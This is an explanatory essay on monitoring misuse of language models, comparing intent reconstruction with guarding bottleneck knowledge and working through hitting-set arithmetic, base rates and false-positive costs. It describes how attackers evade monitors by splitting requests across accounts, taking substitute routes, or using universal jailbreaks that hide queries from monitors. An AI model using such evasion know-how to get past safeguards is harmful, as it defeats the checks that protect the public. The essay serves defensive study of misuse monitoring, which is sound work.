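# Monitoring bottleneck knowledge versus inferring an attacker's intent

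## Two ways to detect misuse that arrives in pieces

Companies that sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, try to keep people from using them to build weapons or break into computer networks. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. The larger developers also run a monitor, a separate program (often another language model) that reads the messages between the user and the model and can block them. Both defences work best when someone asks outright for something forbidden.

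Many attackers do not ask outright for what they want. Carrying out a harmful goal takes a sequence of steps, called the *pathway*, and help with many of those steps looks innocent on its own. *Decomposition* means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable and combining the answers where the company can't see. A defender can respond in two broad ways. One is *intent reconstruction*, which means judging from many requests together what the sender is trying to do. The other is to guard only the few steps that the attack needs and that are hard to complete without help, regardless of the sender's aims.

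Both methods appear in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a list of safeguards from an association of leading AI developers. Filters on requests and answers can look for the key steps of weapons development, while abuse monitoring tracks how a person uses the model over time. The taxonomy lists drawbacks for both. Attackers may get past a filter by splitting their requests or spreading them over several accounts, and the filter may block legitimate scientific questions. Monitoring over time may flag ordinary research too, and it also raises privacy concerns.

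### Why refusing requests one at a time fails

A restaurant keeps the recipe of its house sauce secret, and its waiters refuse anyone who asks for it. A rival cook therefore asks on Monday only whether the sauce contains nuts. On Wednesday a friend of his asks about dairy, and later that week another friend asks how long a jar keeps and how the kitchen stops the sauce from splitting. Guests with allergies ask the first two questions every day, so a good waiter answers them. A more perceptive waiter would do no better, because no single question looks suspicious and only the rival puts the answers together to work out the recipe.

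A *stateless monitor*, which judges one request or conversation alone, is in the waiter's position. The guest with the allergy has made a *matched benign request*, which is a legitimate request for the same capability that an attacker needs. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that classifying the current request better cannot remove this ambiguity. The monitor may turn away an honest user by blocking the request, or give an attacker a missing piece by allowing it.

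Real campaigns have spread misuse across requests that look harmless individually. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a case in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants often do, and no single cover letter reveals the false identity that made the applications fraudulent.

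### Reconstructing the intent

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by its input, when it checks, and how it turns that input into a suspicion score. Once the score reaches a threshold, the system blocks the interaction or passes it to a human reviewer. The operator sets the threshold, taking into account how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. Intent reconstruction mainly changes the input, because it needs a *stateful monitor*, which also uses earlier requests or conversations.

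The simplest version monitors each account separately. In Brown and colleagues' 2025 design, the monitor stores a user's past requests and answers, reads them together, and blocks the user once there is enough evidence of misuse. An attacker who spreads requests across several accounts evades this, because no single account's history contains enough evidence.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a monitor that looks across accounts. The monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It then converts the request and the surrounding conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. If the embedding is near an existing group of earlier requests, from any account, the monitor adds the new request to that group; otherwise it starts a new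 one. Each group has a store of suspicious entries, with duplicates removed. A second language model reviews the new request if it looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright, or if the highest scores in its group add up to more than a set limit. This model reads the request alongside the stored entries and decides whether to allow or refuse it. Only a small fraction of traffic reaches the second model, which keeps the added computation manageable.

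The method requires *linkage*, evidence that requests from different sessions or accounts come from the same actor. Similar content is weak evidence of this, because two strangers with similar problems will end up in the same group. The second model then has to distinguish one campaign from two people who happen to do the same job.

Timing is also a problem for intent reconstruction. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as useful only if it comes after an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) makes its first harmful commitment and before it carries out the overall goal. An earlier flag may interrupt innocent work, and a later one cannot undo the damage. Intent reconstruction needs to gather evidence first, so its flags tend to come late in that interval.

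A refusal is the mildest consequence, but a company can also suspend the account, with or without having a person read the conversations first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI uses both automatic and human-led review for enforcement.

### Guarding the hard steps

A *bottleneck step* is a necessary step in the pathway that most attackers cannot complete without outside help. *Bottleneck knowledge* is the information or skill that lets an attacker complete it. In cyber defence, "bottleneck" can have a broader meaning. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) defines it as an attack stage that presents significant hurdles, including time, effort and scalability as well as knowledge. The broader meaning matters for AI because a model can save an expert a month of tedious work as well as teach a beginner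 something new.

A monitor for bottleneck knowledge can be stateless. It reads the current request, the answer, or both, and needs no memory of earlier ones, though the company may keep a log for other reasons. It flags any exchange that scores above the threshold for a guarded category, whatever reason the user gives. In the restaurant, the waiters would answer everybody's questions about nuts and dairy but tell nobody how the kitchen stops the sauce from splitting. They would not need notes on guests, and sending more friends to ask that question would not help the rival. He would still get the answer if he could break the question into three innocent ones.

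After the trigger, the system usually withholds the answer, but some designs are gentler. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that on a clear match the system should refuse and explain which credentials would unlock the answer. On a borderline match, the model would still answer, but the system would keep a fuller log for later review. Users with verified credentials would get answers without interruption.

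False alarms can disrupt work outside the subject being monitored. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might flag legitimate activity, which could slow, pause or stop tasks, including those unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Counting what a user has obtained

*Capability accumulation* falls between these two strategies. It means recording which components of a known attack a user has obtained, whatever reason the user gives. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), which presents a detector of the same name, argues that intent and capability should be separate signals. Intent is a property of the request, which users can reword at will. It is harder to disguise capability, because it shows in what the model produced.

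The monitor reads only the model's answers, not the user's wording. Experts list attacks in advance and break each one into components. After every session, the monitor adds the components that the answers supplied to an inventory for that user. Entries are never removed, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting or by hiding the relevant sessions among harmless ones. Repeated requests for the same component count only once. When the inventory holds a set fraction of the components of any listed attack, the monitor flags the user and gives a reason that a reviewer can check, such as that the user has obtained four of the six components of a particular attack.

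Like intent reconstruction, the method keeps a record of earlier requests, so it needs a way to link them to the same user. Isak and Dressman follow a single user ID and assume that the attacker does not spread the work over several accounts. Like bottleneck monitoring, the method relies on a list written in advance, and it will miss an attack that nobody thought to list. It also counts components that are common in honest work. A web developer may well collect a login form and some code for sending email, both on their list of capabilities, without intending fraud.

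### Four tests for bottleneck knowledge

Plenty of knowledge is useful to an attacker without being worth guarding. A piece of bottleneck knowledge makes a good target for a monitor if it passes four tests:

1. The pathway needs it.
2. The attacker cannot easily get it elsewhere.
3. A monitor can recognise it in a single exchange.
4. Few legitimate users ask for it.

Need and scarcity follow from the definition of a bottleneck step. They are facts about the attack, but they vary with the path taken and the attacker. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that a threat often has several paths to the harm, so a step may be indispensable on one and absent from another. The paper also considers software developers who attack their own employer. A step that requires general programming skill would not stop them, but it might well stop an outsider with no technical background. The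 claim that most attackers cannot complete a step is therefore meaningless unless it specifies which attackers.

Scarcity is also a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that information relevant to biological and chemical weapons is already accessible on the internet, and that AI systems let novices find it and put it in context faster than searching would. The relevant quantity is *uplift*, the improvement in an attacker's chance of success that comes from using an AI system. Brown and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, put a version of it into a formula:

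Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share of them that an attacker completes by exploiting a strong model with safeguards, and r_weak is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes when the attacker simply asks. If the weaker model already solves the tasks, the difference is close to zero and guarding the strong model prevents little misuse. This baseline can also change over time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards on one company's model may become obsolete once other developers train equally capable models without any. A step that is scarce this year can therefore fail the second test next year.

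A made-up pathway with five steps, A to E, shows how a step can pass some of the tests and fail others. Every attacker needs A, but any textbook covers it, so guarding it protects nobody. B is scarce and easy to recognise, but attackers can avoid it by taking another route to the same harm. C is scarce and every route needs it, but a request for help with it looks like a routine calculation. Only the neighbouring requests would reveal its purpose, so detecting it requires a stateful monitor. D is necessary, scarce and easy to recognise, but a whole profession asks about it every working day. Only E passes all four tests, and some pathways may have no such step.

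The most common problem with monitoring bottleneck knowledge is probably that legitimate users need it too. A skill hard enough to stop a novice is often one that experts also want help with. For example, the International AI Safety Report cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Help of that quality would be valuable to an attacker, but working virologists also have every reason to ask for it.

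### Recognising the step without knowing the person

Even if a monitor identified every guarded step without error, that would not reveal who is asking or why. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two imagined worlds. In both, a service receives requests A, B and C from three accounts that it cannot connect, and the three answers together complete a harmful task. In one world, a single person holds all three accounts and combines the answers, while in the other, three strangers each wanted one answer for their own purposes. The requests have the same wording and order in both worlds, so any rule that works from this record must give the same result in both, although only one contains an attack.

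Further analysis of the same record cannot show whether one person has collected the answers, because that happens outside the service. Computing embeddings, drafting candidate answers or consulting more models may still improve the service's understanding of what each request is for.

Asking the user for a reason is not much better. According to Wybitul, most requests lie in a grey zone where the same answer is harmless or harmful depending on who wants it and why, and safety systems usually infer that context from the text of the request, where the user can invent it. Models do react to how a request is framed. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test set that presents the same underlying task with benign, ambiguous and malicious wording, finds that behaviour on the ambiguous versions often shifts with small changes in phrasing. Wybitul proposes using evidence from outside the conversation, such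 as a confirmed institutional affiliation. Sun and colleagues likewise exempt independent proof of identity or authorisation from their result, because it adds information missing from the record of requests.

Not knowing which users are connected is most damaging to intent reconstruction, because its verdict depends on those connections. A bottleneck monitor depends on them less. If it refuses B to everyone, it doesn't matter whether someone would have combined A, B and C. The refusal also affects people who want B for legitimate reasons, and the fourth test is meant to limit that harm.

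### Three questions about a guarded step

Whether to guard a step then turns on three questions.

*Coverage* is the share of attack routes, or of attackers, that must pass a monitored point. The two shares can differ widely. A step on seven of ten known routes covers 70% of those routes, but if most attackers use the other three, it covers less than half of the attackers.

The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate requests or users that a monitor flags or blocks. Sun and colleagues measure it separately for matched benign requests and for ordinary traffic, which is useful because a low overall rate can hide a high rate within a smaller group. If one legitimate request in a thousand concerns the guarded step, and the monitor blocks all of those and no other legitimate requests, the overall rate is only 0.1%, but the rate among people with a legitimate use for the answer is 100%.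 Even when the rate is low, most flags can fall on honest users because attackers are rare.

An attacker may get around bottleneck monitoring by taking a route without the guarded step, getting the knowledge from another source, or splitting the step into smaller requests that the monitor does not recognise. Published tests probably overstate how well this monitoring works. Pramod and colleagues, who built one of several benchmarks of decomposed misuse, concede that nobody can list all harmful aims in advance and that real adversaries can be more inventive than any test set.

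## What it costs to guard a necessary step

A guard on a step refuses honest users as well as attackers. A defender wants the guard that refuses the fewest legitimate requests and still blocks every route to the harm. Anyone who knows those routes, and how often honest users ask for each step, can calculate which guard that is.

### Closing every route

A route is a set of steps, all of which the attacker has to complete. Suppose one route needs steps P, Q and R, and another needs P, S and T. Refusing help with P closes both routes, and so does refusing Q and S together. Refusing Q and R does not, because the attacker can still use P, S and T. To close every route, a guard must cover at least one step from each. A set of steps that does this is called a *hitting set*.

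The idea entered computer security through the study of network break-ins. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) analyzed attack graphs, which show every sequence of actions that leads an intruder to a goal. They call a set of actions critical if the intruder cannot reach the goal without using at least one of them. They proved that finding the smallest critical set is equivalent to finding the smallest hitting set. That problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

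A simple shortcut comes reasonably close to the smallest hitting set. The defender repeatedly blocks the step that lies on the most open routes until no route is open. If no step lies on more than k routes, the resulting set is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times as large as the smallest one, or about 2.9 times for k = 10.

For misuse of AI models, the computation is probably easier than knowing every way an attacker could complete a stage. A pathway with ten stages and two ways of completing each has 1,024 routes, but a defender who knows both ways of completing a single stage can close all the routes by blocking those two.

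Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Trust a Few*, find the same structure in cryptographic protocols. They ask which assumptions, such as a key staying secret, a protocol must trust to meet its security goal. Their answer is the collection of minimal hitting sets over all the minimal attacks. Each of these sets contains at least one assumption that stops each minimal attack, and no assumption can be dropped from it. Every attack has a set of assumptions that would each stop it, and the attack is minimal if no other attack's set is a proper subset of its own. For guarded steps, this means a defender can ignore any route that contains all the steps of a shorter one, since whatever closes the shorter route also closes the longer one.

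They also show that several minimal hitting sets may exist, with no mathematical reason to prefer one. The set is unique only when every minimal attack can be stopped in exactly one way. Most routes to misuse have several steps that a monitor could block, so the defender usually has a choice. Choosing the set with the fewest steps is a poor rule, because guarding one popular step can cause more refusals than guarding three obscure ones.

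### From steps to single requests

The attacker combines the answers outside the service, so Sun and colleagues apply the hitting-set idea to individual requests. A service that could see who combines the answers could refuse one request from the attacker and serve everybody else, instead of blocking a whole step.

Suppose a task needs one answer about P and one about Q, and the service receives three requests for P and two for Q. Any of the six possible pairs might come from one person, so if the service answers even one request of each kind, that pair could complete the task. To be certain of preventing this, the service has to refuse all three requests for P or both requests for Q, which means at least two refusals. Refusing one request of each kind also takes two refusals, but it leaves two pairs that could complete the task.

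Certainty is expensive, and a defender may prefer to accept some risk in exchange for fewer refusals. Sun and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the exact rate of exchange. For every protected task, count the matched benign requests for each step that the task needs, and keep the lowest count. D is the sum of these lowest counts over all the tasks. B is the number of matched benign requests that the defender expects to block during one campaign, meaning one complete run by an attacker at a target. The lowest attack success rate that any defender can achieve is then

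ASR(B) = max(0, 1 − B/D)

ASR here is the *worst-task* rate, meaning the attacker's success rate on the task the defence protects least. With D = 200 and a budget of 50 refusals, the attacker still succeeds three times in four. The rate falls to zero only if the defender is prepared to make all 200 refusals.

The service cannot distinguish the attacker's request for a step from c matched benign requests. A policy that blocks the attacker's request with probability p must therefore block each benign request with the same probability, which turns away c × p benign requests on average. The same protection turns away 2,000 times as many benign requests at a step that receives 10,000 of them as at a step that receives five. The defender turns away the fewest by doing all the blocking for a task at its least requested step, and adding up these minimums over the tasks gives D.

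In theory, a defender can reach this limit. Before the campaign, it tosses one private coin, weighted to land heads with probability B/D. On heads it refuses every request for the least requested step of every task, and on tails it refuses nothing. Using one coin for all tasks matters because with two tasks and a separate fair coin for each, an attacker who needs only one success gets it 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a shared coin.

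The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The attacker settles the requests in advance and makes one attempt at each step.
- The listed steps are the only route to the harm.
- Each matched request counts towards one step of one task, so no refusal protects two tasks at once.
- Nothing visible to the service, including the history of each account, makes the attacker's request stand out from the matched benign ones.
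- The defender knows which step of each task has the least benign demand, and makes its random choice once per campaign.

The coin toss is the least realistic of these. A service cannot tell where a campaign begins, and an attacker who is refused today can try again after the next toss. A guard that always refuses the step needs no coin, and retrying does not help the attacker as long as the monitor recognises every attempt. Sun and colleagues' extension of the theorem to retries supports this. If utility is measured by the share of honest users who never get their answer, the utility lost for a given level of protection does not change with the number of attempts.

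Honest users who retry raise the share of requests that are refused. Suppose 100 people each make one request, and the 10 who want the guarded step ask once more after being refused. The service then refuses 20 of 110 requests, or 18%, although it has refused only 10% of its users.

### What a substitute does to the price

The assumption that there is only one route matters most for bottleneck monitoring, because an attacker who meets a guarded step will look for a way around it. An invented example shows how this changes the resources needed for monitoring.

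A task needs steps A, B and C. Each month, legitimate users make 10,000 requests for help with A, 2,000 for B and 5 for C. Guarding C leads to the fewest refusals, at five a month. If an attacker can replace C with a substitute, C2, which gets 400 legitimate requests a month, the task has two routes. Theorem 1 then no longer applies, but the hitting-set argument still does. Refusing A or B closes both routes. A defender who leaves A and B unguarded has to refuse both C and C2, which means 405 refusals a month. A second substitute, C3, with 3,000 legitimate requests a month, raises that to 3,405. Guarding B then leads to fewer refusals, at 2,000 a month.

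| Ways to complete the third step | Cost of guarding A | Cost of guarding B | Cost of guarding every version of the third step | Cheapest guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | C, at 5 |
| C or C2 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 405 | C and C2, at 405 |
| C, C2 or C3 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3,405 | B, at 2,000 |

Guarding a bottleneck step that has substitutes means guarding the substitutes too, which adds refusals of benign requests until guarding some other step would cause fewer. The number of substitutes matters less than how many honest people use them. If C2 had only three benign requests a month, guarding both versions would mean refusing eight benign requests instead of five, an increase few people would notice.

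A defender who doesn't know about C2 will keep guarding only C. The company's statistics will look excellent, with five false positives a month and perhaps no complaints, while attackers get through freely by the other route. A low false positive rate is therefore not evidence that a guard works. The defender also needs some reason to think the list of routes is complete.

An attacker may be able to get some substitutes without using the service. If C is available elsewhere, refusing it achieves nothing, and the lowest-cost useful guard is again B, at 2,000. If A and B are also available elsewhere, no guard works. Mittal and Thakkar treat the equivalent case separately in their setting, where no amount of trust is enough if no available assumption rules out an attack.

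The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect. A hitting set counts every open route as a complete failure, as if C3 were just as good for the attacker as C. A substitute may be slower, need more skill, or fail more often, in which case guarding C would still prevent some attacks by pushing people onto a worse route. The table omits this benefit. To include it, the defender needs to estimate how likely each route is to succeed. Jha and colleagues describe a separate analysis for network break-ins that attaches such probabilities to an attacker's actions where data exist. For most routes to a weapon, nobody has published such figures.

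### Prices in a set of 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues built a dataset to estimate the quantities in their theory. They started from 500 synthetic programming tasks with an unauthorised overall purpose and ran them only in a closed test environment. Each task requires two to six outputs, and automatic tests check each one. Producing one output is an *operation*, which corresponds to a step in the theory.

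After using nine tasks to develop their procedure, they screened the remaining 491. A task had to meet three conditions:

1. Two commercial models both refuse the task when someone asks for it outright.
2. A weaker model that stands in for the attacker's own cannot complete the task unaided.
3. The commercial service answers a separate request for each operation, and the answers pass their tests both singly and when put together.

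These conditions left 262 tasks. The researchers then had language models rewrite each operation request in harmless settings, varying the language, organisation and tone. A rewrite counted as a matched benign request only if the service's answer to it passed the same tests as the answer to the original. The researchers kept the 91 tasks in which every operation had at least ten matched requests. These tasks had 365 operations and 11,393 matched benign requests, with 10 to 53 for each operation.

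The least requested operations from each of the 91 tasks together have 1,998 matched requests, so D = 1,998. To stop every task, a defender has to deny 17.54% of matched benign requests. Stopping half of the tasks requires denying 5.76%, and stopping a quarter requires denying 2.23%.

The burden grows faster than the protection because the defender guards the least burdensome tasks first. At 2.23%, three-quarters of the tasks are still unguarded, and an attacker who is free to choose will pick one of them. To cut the attacker's success by a quarter on *every* task, a defender has to follow the straight line of Theorem 1 and accept a quarter of the 17.54% burden, or about 4.4%. A 2.23% burden makes sense for a company that ranks harms and wants to prevent some of them, or that faces attackers with fixed goals. It gives very little protection against an attacker who will settle for any harm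 on the list.

These percentages depend partly on how the researchers built the set. Each task has about four operations. If every operation had the same number of matched requests, blocking one operation per task would deny about a quarter of the requests, and Sun and colleagues get 24.93% in a version with exactly one request per operation. The figure for the real set is lower, at 17.54%, because demand varies a little between operations. The least requested operation of a task has 22 matched requests on average, while the average over all operations is 31. No task in the set resembles the invented example, where honest users asked for A two thousand times as often as for C and the guard on C denied 0.04% of requests.

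#### What lowers the price, and what raises it

Sun and colleagues also varied some of the theorem's assumptions. When tasks share operations, one refusal can protect several tasks at once. Merging operations across tasks until 80% were shared cut the loss from stopping everything by about a quarter, from 17.54% to 13.41%. This reduction is useful to a defender with a long list of related harms, but the loss stays in the same range.

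Recognising regular users makes a far larger difference. If the honest requests for an operation all come from a stable group that the service has seen before, and the attacker arrives under a new identity, the service can refuse the first request from any unfamiliar group and serve the familiar ones. Stopping every task then requires refusing only about 0.80% of requests, roughly one per task. This works only against an attacker who tries once, because the service would accept a second request from the same group. The drop from 17.54% to 0.80% shows how much a guard could gain from knowing its regular users, for instance through the verified credentials that Wybitul proposes.

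Waiting to see how a task unfolds means denying more requests. On a smaller sample of 2,167 matched requests, the researchers ran a monitor that recognised every operation perfectly, kept one running tally across all users, and refused any request that would have completed a task. This stopped every attack but denied 22.35% of the matched requests, whereas blocking the least requested operation of each task would have denied 17.12%. A running tally blocks whichever operation comes last, which may be one that many people request. A defender who already knows which step has the least demand can guard it from the start and deny fewer requests. That favours bottleneck monitoring over capability accumulation when the service cannot link accounts, but only if the defender has ranked the steps correctly.

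The rate of wrongly refused requests also depends on the denominator. In one of the study's replays, only 0.061% of benign traffic concerned a listed operation, so the perfect tally would have refused about 0.016% of all legitimate requests, which most companies would think negligible. Sun and colleagues prefer to report refusals as a percentage of matched requests, because adding unrelated traffic lowers the overall figure without stopping any more attacks.

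### The cases that the study leaves out

The third screening condition admitted a task only if the service would answer every piece of it. The study's figures therefore describe the hardest case for a bottleneck monitor, in which no step is objectionable in itself and a guard has to refuse requests that a reasonable service would otherwise answer. The condition excluded pathways with one plainly dangerous step, where guarding a step should work best.

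The condition seems to have excluded few tasks, if any, because of refusals. Sun and colleagues attribute all 229 rejections to code that did not run or did not fit together. The tasks probably drew few refusals because they are programming exercises made of small functions, and a single small function is rarely alarming. Weapons pathways and other kinds of cyberattack may well be different.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of security requests with both defensive and offensive uses, has tasks whose steps do not all look equally innocent. Its 430 tasks come from software with known vulnerabilities, and each has three phases: explaining a flaw, demonstrating that it is real, and exploiting it. An attacker can do little with the explanation but a great deal with the exploit. A service could therefore answer requests for explanations and refuse requests for exploits without knowing anything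 about the sender, though it would also refuse professional testers, who write exploits too.

The rule of at least ten matched requests per operation also excludes, by design, any task with a step that honest users hardly ever want. Such tasks could be stopped by refusing few honest requests, and in the theory, guarding a necessary step with no honest demand means refusing none. Among the tasks that remain, even the quarter that require the fewest refusals take about 11 each to stop, barely above the minimum that the rule allows.

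More fundamentally, the matched requests don't measure how many people want the answer. Language models wrote them, and the number for each operation depends on how many rewrites the researchers generated and how many passed the tests. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their benign requests as constructed controls that do not estimate what happens in deployment. So 17.54% is a fair test of the theory but a poor forecast of the figure any company would see in deployment. The true figure for a given step could be a hundred times lower, or it could be higher.

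Real chat logs give some idea of how demand could be measured. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied campaigns that use many accounts to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. In a public log of chatbot conversations, 1.48% of ordinary queries fell in the area useful to such a campaign, and 0.25% of accounts belonged to people working on the same kind of task. These figures cover model copying in consumer chat from 2023 and 2024 and don't transfer to weapons or cyberattacks. But they come from real queries and suggest that legitimate demand for a specialised capability can be small.

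Khilar also reaches the same trade-off as Theorem 1 by a different argument. Suppose that in a share π of weeks a group of ordinary users behaves exactly as the campaign would. A monitor that may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks can catch the campaign with probability at most α/π. If such a group appears in one week out of five and the limit on false alarms is 1% of weeks, the monitor catches at most 5% of campaigns. As in Theorem 1, a monitor can catch campaigns reliably with few false alarms only when few honest users resemble the attacker.

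*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) examined what real users ask language models about security. A third of the prompts were requests for general knowledge. Others were requests for defensive tasks, such as judging whether a web address is safe, or offensive ones, such as writing malicious code. The study sorts requests by theme. To estimate how much a guard would burden legitimate users, someone would have to sort requests by the capability the answer provides, then count the legitimate requests for each necessary step and every known substitute.

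A company that runs a large model could do this with its own logs, but the count would understate honest demand for a step it has long guarded, because users stop asking for things that a service always refuses. The count would also go out of date. Khilar found that the correlation in ordinary users' behavior, which sets the limit on detection in that study, doubled between two periods of the same log.

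## What can be inferred from scattered requests

A company can refuse to answer a question without deciding whether the person asking is an attacker. It does have to decide that before banning an account or calling the police, and often its only evidence is scattered requests that look harmless. How much it can infer from them depends first on how rare attackers are.

### Rare attackers and false alarms

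Suppose a service has 10 million users, ten of them attackers, and a monitor that flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of honest users. It would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 honest users, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged users would be an attacker.

Anyone who hears "0.1% false positives" and concludes that a flagged user is almost certainly guilty has committed the base-rate fallacy, which means forgetting how rare the thing was to begin with. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked out its consequences for programs that search a computer system's logs for break-ins. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

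P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Axelsson imagined a site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so about 2 in every 100,000 records show signs of an intrusion. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be real. Missing some intrusions affects this share much less. If the detector finds 70% of them and the false alarm rate stays at 1 in 100,000, the share of real alarms drops only from 66% to 58%.

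Security staff also have to read the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on how they cope with false ones, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so much misuse. In Pramod and colleagues' main set of decomposed tasks, half of the conversations are harmful. The researchers therefore avoid measures that depend on that proportion, and report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of benign conversations. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but on the invented service a 10% rate would produce a million false flags if each user had just one conversation.

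### Watching only the people near the hard step

Now suppose that all ten attackers and 2,000 honest users ask about a bottleneck step. If the company applies the same monitor only to these people, it flags nine attackers and two honest users. About four in five flags are now correct, even though the monitor is no more accurate than before, because the company has stopped monitoring the nearly 10 million people who never asked about the step.

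The comparison is too kind to bottleneck monitoring, because those 2,000 people are not typical users. They are probably virologists or professional security testers, whose questions look far more like an attacker's than a request for a dinner recipe does. An error rate measured on everybody will probably be too low for them. The number of false flags depends heavily on how much worse it gets:

| Share of the 2,000 honest users flagged | Honest users flagged | Attackers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
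|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 9 | 82% |
| 1% | 20 | 9 | 31% |
| 10% | 200 | 9 | 4% |
| 90% | 1,800 | 9 | 0.5% |

In the last row, the monitor cannot distinguish attackers from experts at all. A flag is still more than five times as likely to be right as one from the monitor that watched everyone, because attackers make up one in 201 of the people who ask about the step but only one in a million users overall. This part of the advantage doesn't depend on inferring anyone's intent.

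Monitoring bottleneck knowledge depends on recognising the bottleneck step. To find the 2,000 users whose requests involve that step, the company has to run a classifier over all 10 million users. If the classifier wrongly includes one in 10,000 of the others, the group grows by about 1,000 people. The monitor also misses attackers who avoid the step, so if four of the ten attackers take another route, it will flag five or six at most, however well it works.

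The table matters only to a company that wants to serve the experts or punish the attackers, because refusing everyone doesn't require telling the two groups apart.

Intrusion detection offers a loose precedent for watching a short list. Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement and found that detectors that flagged anything unusual had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best detector that searched for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, but the pattern-based detectors did much worse on attacks that were new to them. A bottleneck monitor also relies on someone deciding in advance what to look for, so these results are mildly encouraging about false positives and discouraging about coverage. The tests are more than 25 years old, and the largest used simulated traffic.

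### A hundred chances to catch one attacker

A single flagged request is weak evidence, but an attacker who needs a lot of help gives the monitor many chances to catch them. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris make this argument in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), a plan from the AI safety group Redwood Research for selling access to powerful models that users can still trick into giving dangerous answers.

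They suppose that an attacker needs 100 queries to get enough help with a biological weapon. The monitor flags each of these queries with a probability of only 5%, and flags 0.1% of honest queries. Experts read whatever it flags, and one confirmed query is enough for the company to ban the user and report them to the FBI. The chance that the monitor misses all 100 queries is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

so it catches the attacker 99.4% of the time. A monitor that misses 19 dangerous queries out of 20 can therefore still be a good defence.

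The attacker gets some answers before that happens. At 5% per query, the monitor takes 14 queries to catch half of the attackers, and human review adds a delay. Whether that is soon enough depends on when the most useful answers come. Redwood Research suggests pausing users who have many queries waiting for review.

False positives also add up over many queries. An honest user who sends 100 queries has a 9.5% chance of at least one flag. Across 10 million such users, the experts would have a million queries to read. Redwood Research's plan would avoid this by removing the relevant biology from the main model and offering it only through a separate service that checks passports and charges perhaps five times as much. If 2,000 people each sent 100 queries to that service, the monitor would flag about 200 of them. Like a bottleneck monitor, the plan starts by narrowing the population.

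A company could instead wait until a user has collected several flags. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for intrusion detectors, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. With Redwood Research's rates and 100 queries from each user of the invented service, waiting has a dramatic effect:

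| Flags needed before the company acts | Attackers who reach that number, out of 10 | Honest users who reach it, out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | about 950,000 |
| 3 | 8.8 | about 1,500 |
| 5 | 5.6 | fewer than 1 |

This is a good argument for intent reconstruction. With enough evidence about one person, it no longer matters much that attackers are rare.

The last column is too optimistic, though, because false flags are not independent. A security tester whose work triggers the monitor on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday. If the 2,000 experts trigger it as often as attackers do, at 5% per query, about 1,130 of them will collect five flags. Waiting for five flags removes random false positives, but not those caused by doing the same kind of work as an attacker.

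### When the chances do not add up

#### Misses that come together

The 99.4% figure also assumes that misses are independent. Suppose the monitor still flags 5% of attackers' queries on average, but only because it flags every query from one attacker in 20 and none from the rest. It then catches 5% of attackers, however many queries they send. If half of the attackers face a 10% chance per query and the other half face none, it catches about 50%. For a given average, any variation between attackers lowers the share that the monitor catches.

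One cause of such variation is a *universal jailbreak*. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an automatic or trivially easy way of rewriting any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. If the rewriting also hides the question from the monitor, an attacker who gets one query through can probably get all 100 through. Redwood Research accepts that its plan fails against someone who can consistently bypass the monitors, but hopes that varied monitors will make this very hard, since bans leave attackers few chances to practise.

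Clymer and colleagues suggest a test that does not assume independence. The company pays a red team to attack its safeguards by trying to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It plots how many requests each member has gotten answered against the hours spent. The curve should climb slowly if every request needs its own trick, but with a universal jailbreak it should stay flat during the search and then rise sharply. An average catch rate per query would not show this difference.

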